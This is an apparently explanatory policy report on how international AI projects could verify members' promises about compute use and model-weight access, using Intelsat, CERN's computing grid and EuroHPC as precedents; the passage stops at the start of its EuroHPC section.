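# Verifying compliance with compute and model-access commitments in international AI projects

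## What members would promise and what checking it requires

In a shared AI project, several countries fund and govern AI development together under agreed rules. Members (countries, or bodies they designate) would contribute money, staff, electricity or computer chips in return for votes and some use of the resulting models. They would also promise to use their computing power as declared and to respect rules on who may use or hold the models. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether they keep those promises.

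Suppose three countries agree to train a large model together. Each sets aside 100,000 AI chips in its own data centres and promises to use them only for the joint training run. A few weeks in, the engineers coordinating the work notice that one country is completing its share about a tenth more slowly than the others. Its government blames the cooling system. The other two governments suspect that a tenth of the chips are training a private model, perhaps one that started as a copy of the joint model. They cannot settle this by asking, and it is not obvious what evidence they should demand.

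### Chips, weights and levels of access

AI chips are processors that do very many simple arithmetic operations at once, each called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. "Compute" means either the work the chips do or their capacity to do it. Training a model means passing enormous amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, a little at a time until its outputs improve. Running the finished model on a user's request, called inference, does not change the weights. A large training run ties up a great many chips for months, usually two to four for leading systems, according to a European Commission Joint Research Centre (JRC) technical report on measuring training compute. Running one copy of the finished model takes far fewer chips, so whoever has the weights has most of what the money spent on training bought.

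The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February 2026, sorts access to a model into seven levels, from fully closed to fully open. Three of them cover most of what members would bargain over. With application programming interface (API) access, a member's software sends requests to the operator's servers and receives answers, while the weights stay on those servers. Fine-tuning access lets the member retrain the model through the same kind of connection, for instance to adapt it to a minority language or to legal drafting. A member with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model on its own chips without anyone's permission.

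The operator loses most of its control at that last step. A developer that hosts a model can watch how people use it, limit their requests, update the safeguards and cut off a user who breaks the rules. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer can do none of this with a copy of the weights that somebody has downloaded. A model's abilities can also be copied through an API. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) lists distillation among the threats to AI systems. In distillation, a customer sends a model huge numbers of requests and trains another model on the answers. This can reproduce much of the original's ability without any theft of weights, although the operator does have a log of the requests.

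### Promises about compute and promises about access

Commitments on compute use cover what runs on the chips. A member might promise to deliver a set number of chip-hours to the joint project, to run only workloads on an agreed list, or to keep private training below a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that negotiators can set this threshold as a total number of FLOP or as a speed in FLOP per second. A cap on total FLOP limits the size of a single job, however long it takes, while a cap on FLOP per second limits the size of the machine.

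Commitments on model access concern who may use the model, retrain it or hold its weights. Members would promise not to give outsiders access or pass on copies. The operator would also make promises. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives two examples. A country that shares a model might have to show that the answers other countries receive really come from that model and not from a weaker one under the same name. Or it might have to show that it is sharing the best model it has, which is much harder because the evidence would have to cover every other model it has.

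Members would share some of the necessary information anyway. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, and argues that participants would have to tell one another when a large training run was due, how long it would last, and how much compute and which datasets it would use. He adds that the project could share some of this with rival states to reassure them. But these are declarations, a member's statements about itself, and the members in the three-country example already have many of them.

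### True, complete and still confidential

Checking any declaration requires establishing whether it is both true and complete. The suspected country could file an accurate log of the joint job on 90,000 chips and leave out the other 10,000. Or it could list all 100,000 chips under the joint job and lie about what a tenth of them did.

Nuclear inspection shows the risk of not checking whether declarations are complete. For about twenty years, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on the nuclear material and plants that states had declared. In 1991 it uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, and its governing board then confirmed that inspectors had the right and the duty to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct.

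Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework and adapted it to AI. In their version the inspector has four things to establish:

- The declared training runs and model outputs came about in the way the operator claims.
- The declared work complies with the rules. An operator might openly declare a model that lacked a required approval and hope that nobody noticed.
- The known data centres did no large undeclared jobs on the side.
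- The member has no large hidden data centre, and no big scattered stock of chips that it could use as one.

A member that wants to cheat will do so at whichever of these four points is worst guarded, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance of detection at that point. A member could also exceed a limit overall by staying just under it in its declared work and just under it again in its undeclared work. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each at half the total.

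Their scheme covers only work on the scale of thousands of AI chips running for months. That suits a promise about training, but it suits one about access less well, because a person with an illicit copy of the weights could do real damage with far fewer chips.

A third constraint is that the inspector must not learn the operator's secrets, which rules out the most direct methods. The simplest way to prove what a chip did would be to hand over the weights, the data and the code, but these are exactly what a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would want to steal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief, describes a "transparency-security tradeoff" in which even the location or capacity of a data centre can reveal strategically sensitive information. Baker and colleagues are less concerned about disclosing that kind of information. They note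 that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and they consider a list of data centres much less sensitive than a record of what runs inside them.

The usual idea for the sensitive part is to give the inspector evidence that is useless for anything except checking compliance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network monitoring device that sends the inspector only hashes of a data centre's traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data that reveals almost nothing about the data but changes if anyone alters them. The operator can watch the outgoing line to confirm that only hashes leave.

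### Adding up the compute

To check a declaration about training, an inspector needs some idea of how much compute a given set of chips could have delivered. The JRC gives the standard formula:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak speed that the chips achieve. In language-model training it usually falls between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or the results of earlier calculations. The peak depends on the chip and the number format. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak of nearly 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers.

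At 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, one chip does 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A training run of 10^27 FLOP therefore needs about 29 million chip-days, which is 289 days on 100,000 chips. The three countries, with their 300,000 chips, would finish it in about 96 days. The time depends heavily on utilisation. On 100,000 chips, the same run takes 579 days at 20% and 193 days at 60%.

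An inspector can count chips, look up their peak speed and note the dates. Utilisation is harder to check because the figure comes from the operator's own logs. If the suspected country reports 36% when its chips are achieving 40%, it hides a tenth of its work, or about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP over the 96 days. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A discrepancy of four percentage points, well within the normal range, could therefore hide most of the compute needed to train such a model.

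According to the JRC, the utilisation readings in the logs also do not distinguish between jobs that a chip runs at the same time, such as 16-bit training and 8-bit inference. The JRC recommends assuming the peak speed of the smaller format, which errs towards overstating the compute. Metering electricity does not solve the problem, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power draw alone only weakly limits how many operations could have run.

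A second way to estimate training compute uses the model instead of the hardware. It multiplies the number of weights in use by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six, because training takes about six operations per weight for each token. For Llama 3.1 405B this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. The JRC compared the hardware and model methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. It stresses that both methods are approximate and suggests that rules allow a margin of error. Comparing the two estimates might reveal that a member had understated its compute several-fold, but would not reveal an understatement of 10%. The model-based method also requires the sizes of the model and its dataset, which developers often regard as trade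 secrets.

Members would also have to agree on what to count. The JRC recommends leaving out abandoned experiments and most production of synthetic training data because they do not directly change the final model's weights. That makes sense for a regulator sorting models by likely capability, but a shared project that wants to know what a member did with its chips would have to count that work too.

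### Checking a sample of the records

A large data centre generates far more records than anyone could examine, so the inspector would pick some at random. Suppose that a fraction p of the records is false. One random check misses the falsehood with probability 1 − p, and k independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

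In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 0.1% of records are false, and 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. That chance is the same for a billion records as for a million, provided the false share is the same, so sampling looks practical even for very large data centres.

The formula assumes that records are chosen at random, so the operator cannot predict which ones will be checked. It also assumes that nobody can alter a record afterwards. Hashes make alterations detectable, because an inspector who received a hash at the time can check whether the data the operator later produces match it. The operator must then store the data behind every hash for as long as the agreement requires, so that it can answer a challenge. The inspector must also be able to recognise a false record, which can be difficult with AI workloads because repeating a computation does not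 always reproduce the output exactly. Even if all these conditions are met, sampling tests only whether existing records are true, so it cannot detect chips that produce no records.

Rare violations are much harder to find. If one record in 10,000 is false, the inspector needs about 32,000 checks for the same 96%. If a single record in a billion is false, 3,200 checks have about a three-in-a-million chance of finding it. A private training run lasts weeks and should leave traces in many records, whereas copying a file of weights may happen only once.

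### Why copies are harder to check than chips

Chips are easier to track than model weights because each chip can be in only one place. A member that moves 10,000 chips out of a declared building leaves empty racks behind and needs power and cooling for the chips elsewhere. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes compute as something that outsiders can detect, measure and withhold, whereas people can easily copy and share data and algorithms. Baker and colleagues base their scheme on accounting for compute because electricity has too many other uses and stored data take up too little space. Weights are stored data, and copying them leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds the file where it belongs cannot tell how many other copies exist. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fits on a one-terabyte drive that a person can carry out in a pocket. Nobody can verify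 that every copy has been recalled either, because a member that deletes its file in front of an inspector may have another elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same difficulty with public releases, where hosting sites can take a model down but anyone who saved it still has it. The report also states that, as of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented, which is only mildly reassuring because a successful theft might leave no evidence.

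## Intelsat: weighted votes, shared returns and rules for members' ground stations

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, was a consortium of governments that ran a global network of communications satellites. Its members owned the satellites jointly, and each built and ran the ground stations on its own soil. A shared AI project with a central model and chips in several countries would divide its equipment similarly, and Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends Intelsat as one template for such a project. Intelsat's design matters for verification because ground stations depended on the satellites to relay their signals to each other. Intelsat could therefore monitor its members' transmissions without entering their territory.

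The United States began the project in the early 1960s, when it was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. It wanted a global system that would reach developing countries. Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in 1962, and the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) was formed in February 1963, according to the company's anniversary booklet (COMSAT, 1978). COMSAT was privately owned and had a mandate to set up the system together with organisations from other countries.

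In August 1964, governments opened for signature an interim treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966). Each government either signed a companion Special Agreement itself or named a telecommunications body to sign, pay and vote. Britain named its Postmaster General and the United States named COMSAT. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered all the continents by 1969. A permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), took effect in 1973 with a companion Operating Agreement.

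### COMSAT as member and manager

COMSAT held 61% of the votes and also managed the system. It chose the contractors, signed the contracts, collected the members' money and operated the satellites. A committee of members' representatives set policy, and COMSAT needed the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000. COMSAT also had to give every representative the information he needed to do his job.

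The 1971 agreement took management away from COMSAT, the largest member's company, in stages. An international official, the Secretary General, took over the accounts, the approval of ordinary ground stations, and the job of working out members' bills and votes. COMSAT kept a management contract for up to six years, so for part of the 1970s it still ran the operations centre and collected the technical evidence on the power and frequencies that ground stations used.

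A shared AI project would probably face the same choice, because the member with the best AI company would want that company to host the model. Moving the accounts elsewhere would stop the company from setting the other members' bills, but those members would still depend on the company's logs unless they had their own people or equipment in the data centre.

### Who could block a vote

Under the 1964 agreement, a member's quota was its percentage share of the costs, and it had one vote for each percentage point. Forethought explains that the negotiators based quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The original quotas were:

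| Member | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Twelve other European members | 9.9 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |

Members that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, and the founders' quotas shrank proportionally to accommodate them. The treaty's annex gave the United States a starting quota of 61%, which dilution could reduce to 50.6% (83% of 61%), still a majority. Forethought gives a starting share of 60.1% and a floor of 50.5%, but these figures are inconsistent with the rule, since full dilution would have reduced 60.1% to 49.9%, short of a majority.

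The committee tried to decide unanimously and usually did. When it could not, a simple majority of the votes cast decided most questions, and the United States held a majority on its own. But for fourteen kinds of decision, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own votes by at least 12.5. These included the type of satellite system, budgets, large contracts, launches, the rates charged to users and the general standards for ground stations.

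If COMSAT had wanted to place a large contract for the satellites that would complete global coverage, and all fifteen European members had objected, it would have needed 73.5 votes, its own 61 plus a margin of 12.5. With Canada, Australia and Japan on its side it would have had 69.5, so the Europeans could have blocked the contract. After 60 days without approval, the margin for this kind of contract fell to 8.5, and COMSAT's 69.5 votes would have been just enough. If Japan had then joined the objectors, the contract would still have failed.

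The three largest European members could not have done this by themselves. Even if Britain, France and West Germany had voted no, the United States could have reached the higher margin with Canada, Australia, Italy, Japan and Switzerland, which together had 12.7 votes. None of the fourteen kinds of decision could pass without the United States, because the other members together had only 39 votes. Europe's power to delay also depended on how many countries joined later. Once newcomers held their full 17%, they alone could have given the United States the 12.5 votes it needed.

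The lower margin applied only to certain decisions about the first satellites. General standards for ground stations always needed the full 12.5. But approving a particular station was not among the fourteen kinds of decision, so once a quorum was present, the United States could have decided alone who connected to the satellites. Members of a shared AI project could easily overlook a similar gap, in which a smaller member has a real say over the rules on model access but the largest member still decides each application.

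The 1971 agreement capped any member's vote on the new Board of Governors at 40% and divided the excess equally among the other governors. An important decision then required the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. At the cap, the United States could block a proposal under the two-thirds rule by itself, but it needed three other governors to vote with it to block a proposal that all the rest supported.

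### Returns, contracts and inventions

Members paid for satellite capacity and received a return on the capital they had invested. Intelsat defined a unit of use and set a charge per unit high enough to cover running costs, repay the investment and compensate members for the use of their money. Under the interim rules, it billed members every quarter for the capacity allotted to them, then credited the capital part of the charges to members in proportion to their quotas. A country with a 2% quota and 3% of the use would pay 3% of the charges and receive 2% of the capital return.

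From 1973, a member's use of the system also determined how much it invested. Every March, Intelsat set each member's investment share equal to its percentage of all members' average daily charges over the previous six months. A member could ask for a smaller share if others were willing to take up the difference, but no share could fall below 0.05%. Votes on the board were based only on the part of a member's share that came from international public services and from domestic links across seas or similar barriers. Leasing capacity for ordinary domestic television would therefore increase a country's charges and investment but not its votes.

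Intelsat charged members for the capacity it allotted to them, so it could use the same records to calculate each member's bill, investment share and most of its vote without counting telephone calls. A member that understated its needs would have received less capacity. An AI project could similarly charge for reserved chip-hours at a central data centre instead of for the operations that members report, so it would not have to rely on the operator's utilisation figure. Reserved time is harder to use as a measure when the chips belong to the member, because the project then relies on the member to report what it reserved.

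Contracts were another benefit of membership. Under the 1964 agreement, when bids were comparable in quality, price and timing, Intelsat was supposed to spread the work among member countries roughly in proportion to their quotas. The permanent treaty dropped that rule. Contracts went to the best bid, and ties went to the bid that would do most for worldwide competition.

Members also received technical knowledge, though the 1964 terms were narrower than the free access to all inventions, technical data and information that Forethought describes. Contractors generally had to disclose inventions and data that arose directly from their work for Intelsat. Members, and any person or company in their jurisdiction, could use these without paying royalties, but only to design and make equipment for the joint satellite system. The terms excluded anything about launch rockets, probably because the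 same rockets could carry nuclear warheads. The 1971 terms extended free use to ground stations that worked with the system, and allowed other uses on fair terms agreed with the owner.

Neither agreement gave Intelsat a way to find out whether an engineer who had read a design was using it for a competing satellite. Observing members' signals could not reveal this either. An AI project that gave its members model weights "for civilian research only" would rely on the same sort of promise. The weights would be more immediately useful than a design, since a member could run them the same day.

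### Approving a ground station

No ground station could use the satellites without Intelsat's approval. The member in whose territory the station stood had to apply, even if another organisation owned the station. Under the Operating Agreement, that member was then responsible to Intelsat for keeping the station within the terms of the approval, unless the member's government took on that responsibility for stations the member did not own or operate. Intelsat therefore always knew whom to hold responsible. The board could also set procedures for verifying and monitoring how approved stations performed.

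A standard for stations that mostly use leased capacity gives an idea of what Intelsat's rules for ground stations involved, although Intelsat (2005) issued it several years after becoming a private company. The station's user must submit a transmission plan for Intelsat's approval, along with measurements of the station's sensitivity, which is the ratio of the antenna's gain to the electrical noise in the receiving system. Intelsat cannot determine this from the signals the station sends, because it concerns how well the station receives. The user may take the measurements at the factory or on site, so Intelsat relies on evidence from the party it is checking.

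For one measurement method, another Intelsat standard (posted in 2020) recommends pointing the antenna at strong natural radio sources, such as the supernova remnant Cassiopeia A, as a reference. Members do not control these sources, and an inspector could repeat the test. Intelsat's *IESS–208 (Rev. 6)* (posted in 2020) limits a station's approval to the antenna angles at which it meets the required performance.

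The 2005 standard lets stations connect without submitting measured antenna data if their transmissions stay below a limit on power density, because such weak signals are unlikely to interfere with anyone. A compute threshold also exempts small users, but a member might be able to divide a large training job among several small data centres, whereas many weak ground stations cannot combine into a strong one by accident or in secret.

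### Comparing the signal with the plan

Once a station began to transmit, Intelsat could compare its transmissions with records of the station's authorised capacity, frequencies and power. A monitoring station could pick up and measure the signals that the satellite relayed. The 1971 agreement required the manager to arrange this kind of monitoring, including of satellite power and the frequencies that ground stations used. The 2005 standard also mentions Intelsat's own monitoring stations, which could help measure a link when a user first set it up.

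If a station spread its signal beyond its assigned band, power would appear at a frequency where the plan had none. If it transmitted too strongly, it would take more than its share of the satellite's output and might interfere with neighbouring signals. Either way, the operator would see a mismatch with the plan without asking the station for records.

By the 1980s a satellite operator could run such checks on all of a satellite's traffic, whereas a data-centre inspector has to check a sample. Yuceozsoy (1987) describes a monitor for Australia's national satellite system, AUSSAT, that routinely measured the power, frequency and signal-to-noise ratio of every carrier (each separate radio signal passing through the satellite). AUSSAT was a different operator, but the same physics applies to Intelsat's satellites. The ITU (2018), the United Nations telecommunications agency, still lists detecting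 unauthorised use as one of the reasons for radio monitoring.

These measurements do not reveal the purpose of a signal. Intelsat's treaty allowed specialised services, such as weather or navigation links, on its satellites only for non-military purposes, and set out no procedure for inspecting what those links carried. Power and frequency would look the same for military and non-military uses, so compliance with this rule depended on the application, the contract and the member's honesty.

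Intelsat's monitors also could not detect stations that only received signals, because a receiving antenna sends nothing to the satellite. The satellite's beam covers a whole region, and anyone there with suitable equipment could pick up the signal, although encryption might prevent them from understanding it. Approval rules could bind only the stations that Intelsat knew about. A hidden copy of a model's weights is more like an undetected receiver than an unauthorised transmission, because running the copy on private chips sends nothing back to the project.

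### What followed a breach

Operators had to stop interference within minutes. The 2005 standard requires every station to have either staff present around the clock who can adjust its transmissions or a reliable way to turn them off immediately. Each network must also have a single point of contact that Intelsat can reach. These requirements make sense because a relay satellite amplifies almost anything that arrives on the right frequency. Intelsat could see an offending signal at once but needed the station's operator to stop it.

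Legal penalties took months to apply. A member that failed to pay its capital contribution automatically lost its rights after three months. For other breaches by a member's designated body, the 1971 agreement allowed three months after a formal notice to fix the problem before the board could suspend the member. A suspended member still had to meet its obligations, and the members present, with one vote each, could then expel it by a two-thirds vote. If a government itself broke the treaty, the assembly of governments could remove it directly by a two-thirds vote.

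An accused member had some protection because disputes went to binding arbitration before three people, who could order Intelsat and its members to hand over the information needed to decide the case. The UK Parliament's record of the *Agreement on Arbitration* (1965) shows that, under the interim arrangements, the arbitration procedure came into force only in November 1966, more than two years after Intelsat's founding. By then Intelsat's first satellite had been in orbit for over a year.

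These powers existed on paper, but the members might have been reluctant to expel a large investor. Suspension still had practical force because a member could not take the satellites with it. It could keep its ground stations, but they would have been useless unless another satellite system accepted them. A suspended member of an AI project would be in much the same position if it had used the model through an API, but if it already had the weights, it would lose access to future versions and little else.

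### Building a separate system

Intelsat's founders wanted a single global system. Forethought writes that the interim arrangements ruled out regional systems, but the 1964 agreement only states the aim of a single system and has no article forbidding members from building their own. The United States wanted the permanent treaty to rule out separate systems too. Other members wanted more freedom, and the compromise in the 1971 agreement was a duty to consult.

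A member planning its own domestic satellites had to ask the board whether they were technically compatible with Intelsat's. A member planning an international public system had to provide all relevant information and consult the assembly of governments, which also considered whether the system would do Intelsat "significant economic harm". The board or assembly had six months to respond with recommendations, but the article gave neither the power to forbid a system. Systems built solely for national security were exempt, so members did not have to report them.

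Intelsat kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for more than a decade, but the single system did not last. Forethought describes competition from domestic systems in the 1970s, regional systems such as Eutelsat and Arabsat in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Prices then fell, the end of the Cold War weakened American interest in the project, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

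Intelsat's consultation rule weakened mainly because members no longer agreed that anyone should stop rival systems. They knew those systems existed, since a commercial satellite needs a rocket launch, a place in orbit and registered frequencies, and its owners advertise for customers. A rule that members of an AI project must consult before building competing models could weaken in the same way even if verification worked perfectly. Violations would also be harder to detect than under Intelsat, because a member can train a model without anyone outside the building noticing. An exemption for national security would make this worse, because governments could claim that it covers almost any advanced AI work.

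### The equivalents for models and chips

For a centrally hosted model, a shared AI project could copy most of Intelsat's method. It would approve the computer systems through which each member connects, allot each member processing time and continuously compare each member's use with its allotment. The operator would be better placed than Intelsat because it could refuse a single request without the member's help, and it could read requests unless members had some way of hiding them.

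Members may not want the operator to read their requests to an AI model. Measuring the power of a telephone signal reveals little about the conversation, but a government's requests could contain its draft laws, military plans or industrial research. A cautious agreement might let the operator log only the account, the time and the amount of processing. These records would be enough for billing and enforcing allotments, but they would be weak evidence of whether a member was using the model for a forbidden purpose. Intelsat had roughly the same problem with military traffic.

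The host would also have a limited view of what happens behind a member's connection point. An Intelsat ground station could serve several countries, and the Special Agreement required whoever applied for the station's approval to arrange fair use among them. A member of an AI project might similarly run one gateway for thousands of officials and companies. The host would see the gateway's total traffic but would have to rely on the member's records to know who was using it. It also would not see what happened to the model's answers, which the member could resell or use for distillation.

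The comparison is much less helpful for chips on members' soil. These chips can train and run models without sending anything to the project, so there is no natural point through which all their work must pass. A joint training run creates one for part of the work, because the participating data centres have to exchange results. That is how the engineers in the three-country example spotted the slow member. Intelsat didn't need to investigate a ground station that used less than its allotment, because this caused no problem for anyone. The AI project, however, needs to know what any chips missing from the joint run are doing, and it can't learn that from the run itself.

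To regain a position like Intelsat's, the project would have to add a dependency that chips do not normally have. It might design the chips to stop working without regular permission from outside, or route a data centre's traffic through a monitoring device like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose. Either would let the project monitor members' equipment or partly control it. But the chips and the monitoring device would sit in a building that the member guards, and the member would have months or years to tamper with them. Intelsat's satellites were about 36,000 kilometres up, out of reach of ground station owners.

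## CERN's computing grid and EuroHPC: counting pledged and allocated computing time

Two existing arrangements share computers located in their member countries. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG) processes data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Each year, countries pledge computing to it from their own data centres. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), the EU's joint supercomputing body, buys supercomputers with member countries and allocates time on them. Both keep usable records of who supplied or used how much computing, and both get most of their figures from the machines' operators.

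### How countries pledge computing to the grid

Every member state has one vote on CERN's governing Council, although contributions follow national income, so Germany pays many times more than Bulgaria. The grid is largely separate from this arrangement. National funding agencies sign a memorandum of understanding and promise computing on top of what their countries pay CERN, and a bigger promise brings no extra Council votes. The grid has 165 sites in 42 countries, with 66 signed memoranda and more than a million processor cores (WLCG, 2023). A core is the part of a processor that carries out one stream of instructions. CERN's data centre is Tier 0, the large national centres are Tier 1, and the smaller ones, often at universities, are Tier 2.

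The memorandum puts details that may change in annexes. In WLCG's *Sample MoU*, these include the minimum computing and service levels for membership, each centre's current pledges and the rules for the reviewers. According to WLCG's *New MoU Preparation*, a new site names its funding agency and a representative, and supplies a pledge for the grid's database.

Each year, the four big experiments at the collider (ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb) request the computing they expect to need, and the Computing Resources Scrutiny Group examines their requests. A board of funding agencies then meets in the autumn to settle the following year's computing resources. According to the memorandum quoted in Bird (2017), the board approves the experiments' requests but only "takes note" of countries' pledges. If the pledges fall short, the experiments have to manage with less or persuade somebody to give more.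 The deadline for entering 2027 pledges was 14 September 2026, according to minutes from WLCG (2026).

The scrutiny group's report (Allton, Christakoglou et al., 2023) lists eleven people, nearly all from countries or regions that supply computing. Their main job is to stop the experiments from requesting too much computing. They also review past use, but the group was not designed to catch a country that supplies less than it says it does.

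A site can also own much more computing capacity than it pledges. In spring 2026, the University of Bern's site had about 8,000 cores online, but cut its pledge to 1,000 units of the grid's benchmark, which a hundred ordinary cores could supply. It also cut its storage pledge to 500 terabytes while keeping 2.2 petabytes on its servers. UniBE (2026) explains the storage cut as a way to draw attention to national funding problems, and adds that the site did not plan to retire the equipment. This political gesture is harmless to the physicists, but a shared AI project could not accept such pledges as declarations of capacity, because it would need to know about the other 7,900 cores.

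### A common unit for different processors

A new processor core may do as much work in an hour as an old one does in several, so the grid measures computing with a benchmark that times how quickly a machine runs samples of the experiments' own software. The current version, HEPScore23, was adopted in April 2023 (Giordano, 2026, *HEPiX Benchmarking Working Group Report*). Its unit is the HS23, and a core at the American sites discussed below scores between 10 and 12.

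The formula for FLOP starts from a chip's theoretical peak and needs a utilisation figure from the operator. The benchmark has the advantage of measuring the speed a machine reaches on real work. But the accounts then multiply that speed by the hours logged, so a core that spent half its time waiting for data can still count in full.

The unit also depends on everyone running similar software, which is why graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip that most AI uses) have been hard to measure with it. IN2P3's *Nouvelles de WLCG / FR* (2026), a French status report, gives a rough equivalent of 1,400 HS23 for one NVIDIA T4 chip and 3,200 for the newer L4. Those figures are for a single CMS application, and would be lower for a program that makes less use of the chip. As of April 2026, no experiment was ready to request or accept pledges of GPUs, according to Smirnova (2026), although a GPU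 version of the benchmark was in development. A shared AI project could avoid some of this difficulty by counting hours on named chip models, at least until members contributed different chips.

### One month of American computing

The American contribution to ALICE is a good example because the project published its conversion factors and two separate counts of the same work. *ALICE-USA Computing Project Status Report* (Chakaberia, 2026) gives the pledge as 116,800 HS23, half from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California and half from Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The slides label the reporting month March 2025, but they also mention a fault that began in August 2025, so the correct date is probably March 2026. March has 744 hours in either year.

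owed = pledge × hours in the month = 116,800 × 744 = 86.9 million HS23-hours

delivered = core-hours × benchmark score per core

One count comes from MonALISA, the software ALICE uses to monitor its jobs. The other comes from the grid's central accounting, which relies on the sites' own job records.

| Machines | Core-hours, MonALISA (thousands) | HS23 per core | Delivered, MonALISA (million HS23-hours) | Delivered, central accounting (million HS23-hours) |
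|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, shared cluster | 8,752.6 | 10.0 | 87.53 | 335.26 for all three Berkeley rows |
| Berkeley, ALICE site | 1,366.0 | 12.0 | 16.39 | |
| Berkeley, analysis prototype | 574.3 | 12.0 | 6.89 | |
| Oak Ridge | 2,882.5 | 11.5 | 33.15 | 34.70 |
| Total | 13,575.4 | | 143.96 | 369.96 |
| Share of the amount owed | | | 166% | 426% |

The two counts differ by about 4% for Oak Ridge but by a factor of three for Berkeley. The benchmark can't explain the Berkeley gap, because that would take a score of more than 30 per core, and the project's core-hour figures already differ before any conversion, at 10.7 million in MonALISA and 33.5 million in the central accounts. Chakaberia gives no cause. The higher figure would require about 45,000 cores running continuously all month, and the lower one about 14,400. Counting the processors on site could probably rule out one of the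 figures.

The project's summary for October 2025 to April 2026 reports average delivery of about 190,000 HS23, which is closer to the lower count and about 60% above the obligation. Nobody appears to have gained from the inflated figure, and the project found the discrepancy by comparing the two counts in its own report.

The total also doesn't show how the project met its obligation. Oak Ridge supplied only 76% of its half by MonALISA's count, or 80% by the central one. Lawrencium, a shared cluster at Berkeley that ALICE uses when there is room, made up the difference. Without it, the remaining machines would have delivered about 65% of the US obligation. In 2025 the project also used nearly 140,000 node-hours on Perlmutter, a Berkeley supercomputer made up of many separate computers called nodes, and gave about 80% of those hours to ALICE's grid. But the project runs no accounting there.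 A large machine can therefore do much of the collaboration's work without being credited, which disadvantages only the country that didn't claim the work.

Errors in the central records are common enough that the experiments routinely correct for them. The Computing Resources Scrutiny Group (2024) notes that the accounts properly reflect the experiments' use only after various adjustments. The group sometimes checks the records itself, and it found the experiments' information accurate. The totals are reliable enough to show at least large real changes. Campana (2024) shows a drop in delivered computing in the winter of 2022–23, which he attributes to the energy crisis.

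### What a false report would look like

A site with Oak Ridge's figures would have owed 43.45 million HS23-hours and delivered 33.15 million. It could hide the shortfall by inventing about 900,000 core-hours, which would bring its total to 3.78 million, or by reporting the true core-hours and claiming that each core scored 15.1 instead of 11.5.

The invented hours would appear in the site's records but not in MonALISA, unless the site falsified the monitoring data too. They would also have produced no results. The experiment sends out the jobs and gets files back, so it could ask which simulated collisions came from those 900,000 hours. The false benchmark score is even easier to test, because another site with the same processors could run the same software and get 11.5.

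A smaller overstatement would be harder to detect, because the two counts for Oak Ridge differ by about 4% even when nobody is cheating. A site that added 3% to its hours would look normal. The suspected country in the three-country example is diverting a tenth of its chips, which is above 4%, but not by much.

That country also has a different motive from a physics site. A physics site might want credit for work it did not do, whereas the AI project's main concern is work that a member did but didn't report. The grid's cross-checks help detect the first kind of cheating because the experiment can compare what it sent out with what came back. They would also reveal that 100,000 chips were producing the output of 90,000, but not whether the other 10,000 were training a private model or sitting idle because a cooling pump had broken. Repeating the benchmark might test the claim of a cooling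 failure, but the operator could pause the private job while the benchmark ran.

The grid's accounts leave out work that a site does for anyone else. Lawrencium, for example, also runs research unrelated to ALICE, and the accounts omit it. They only have to show whether a country delivered what it promised, so the grid never had to develop a complete account of any member's machines.

### How EuroHPC turns money into votes and hours

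EuroHPC owns or part-owns the computers whose time it shares. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) set up the present body, which is due to run until the end of 2033. Its members are the EU (represented by the European Commission), the EU countries, several other European states and two non-voting industry associations. Each machine has a host organisation in an EU country, which operates it under a contract with EuroHPC.

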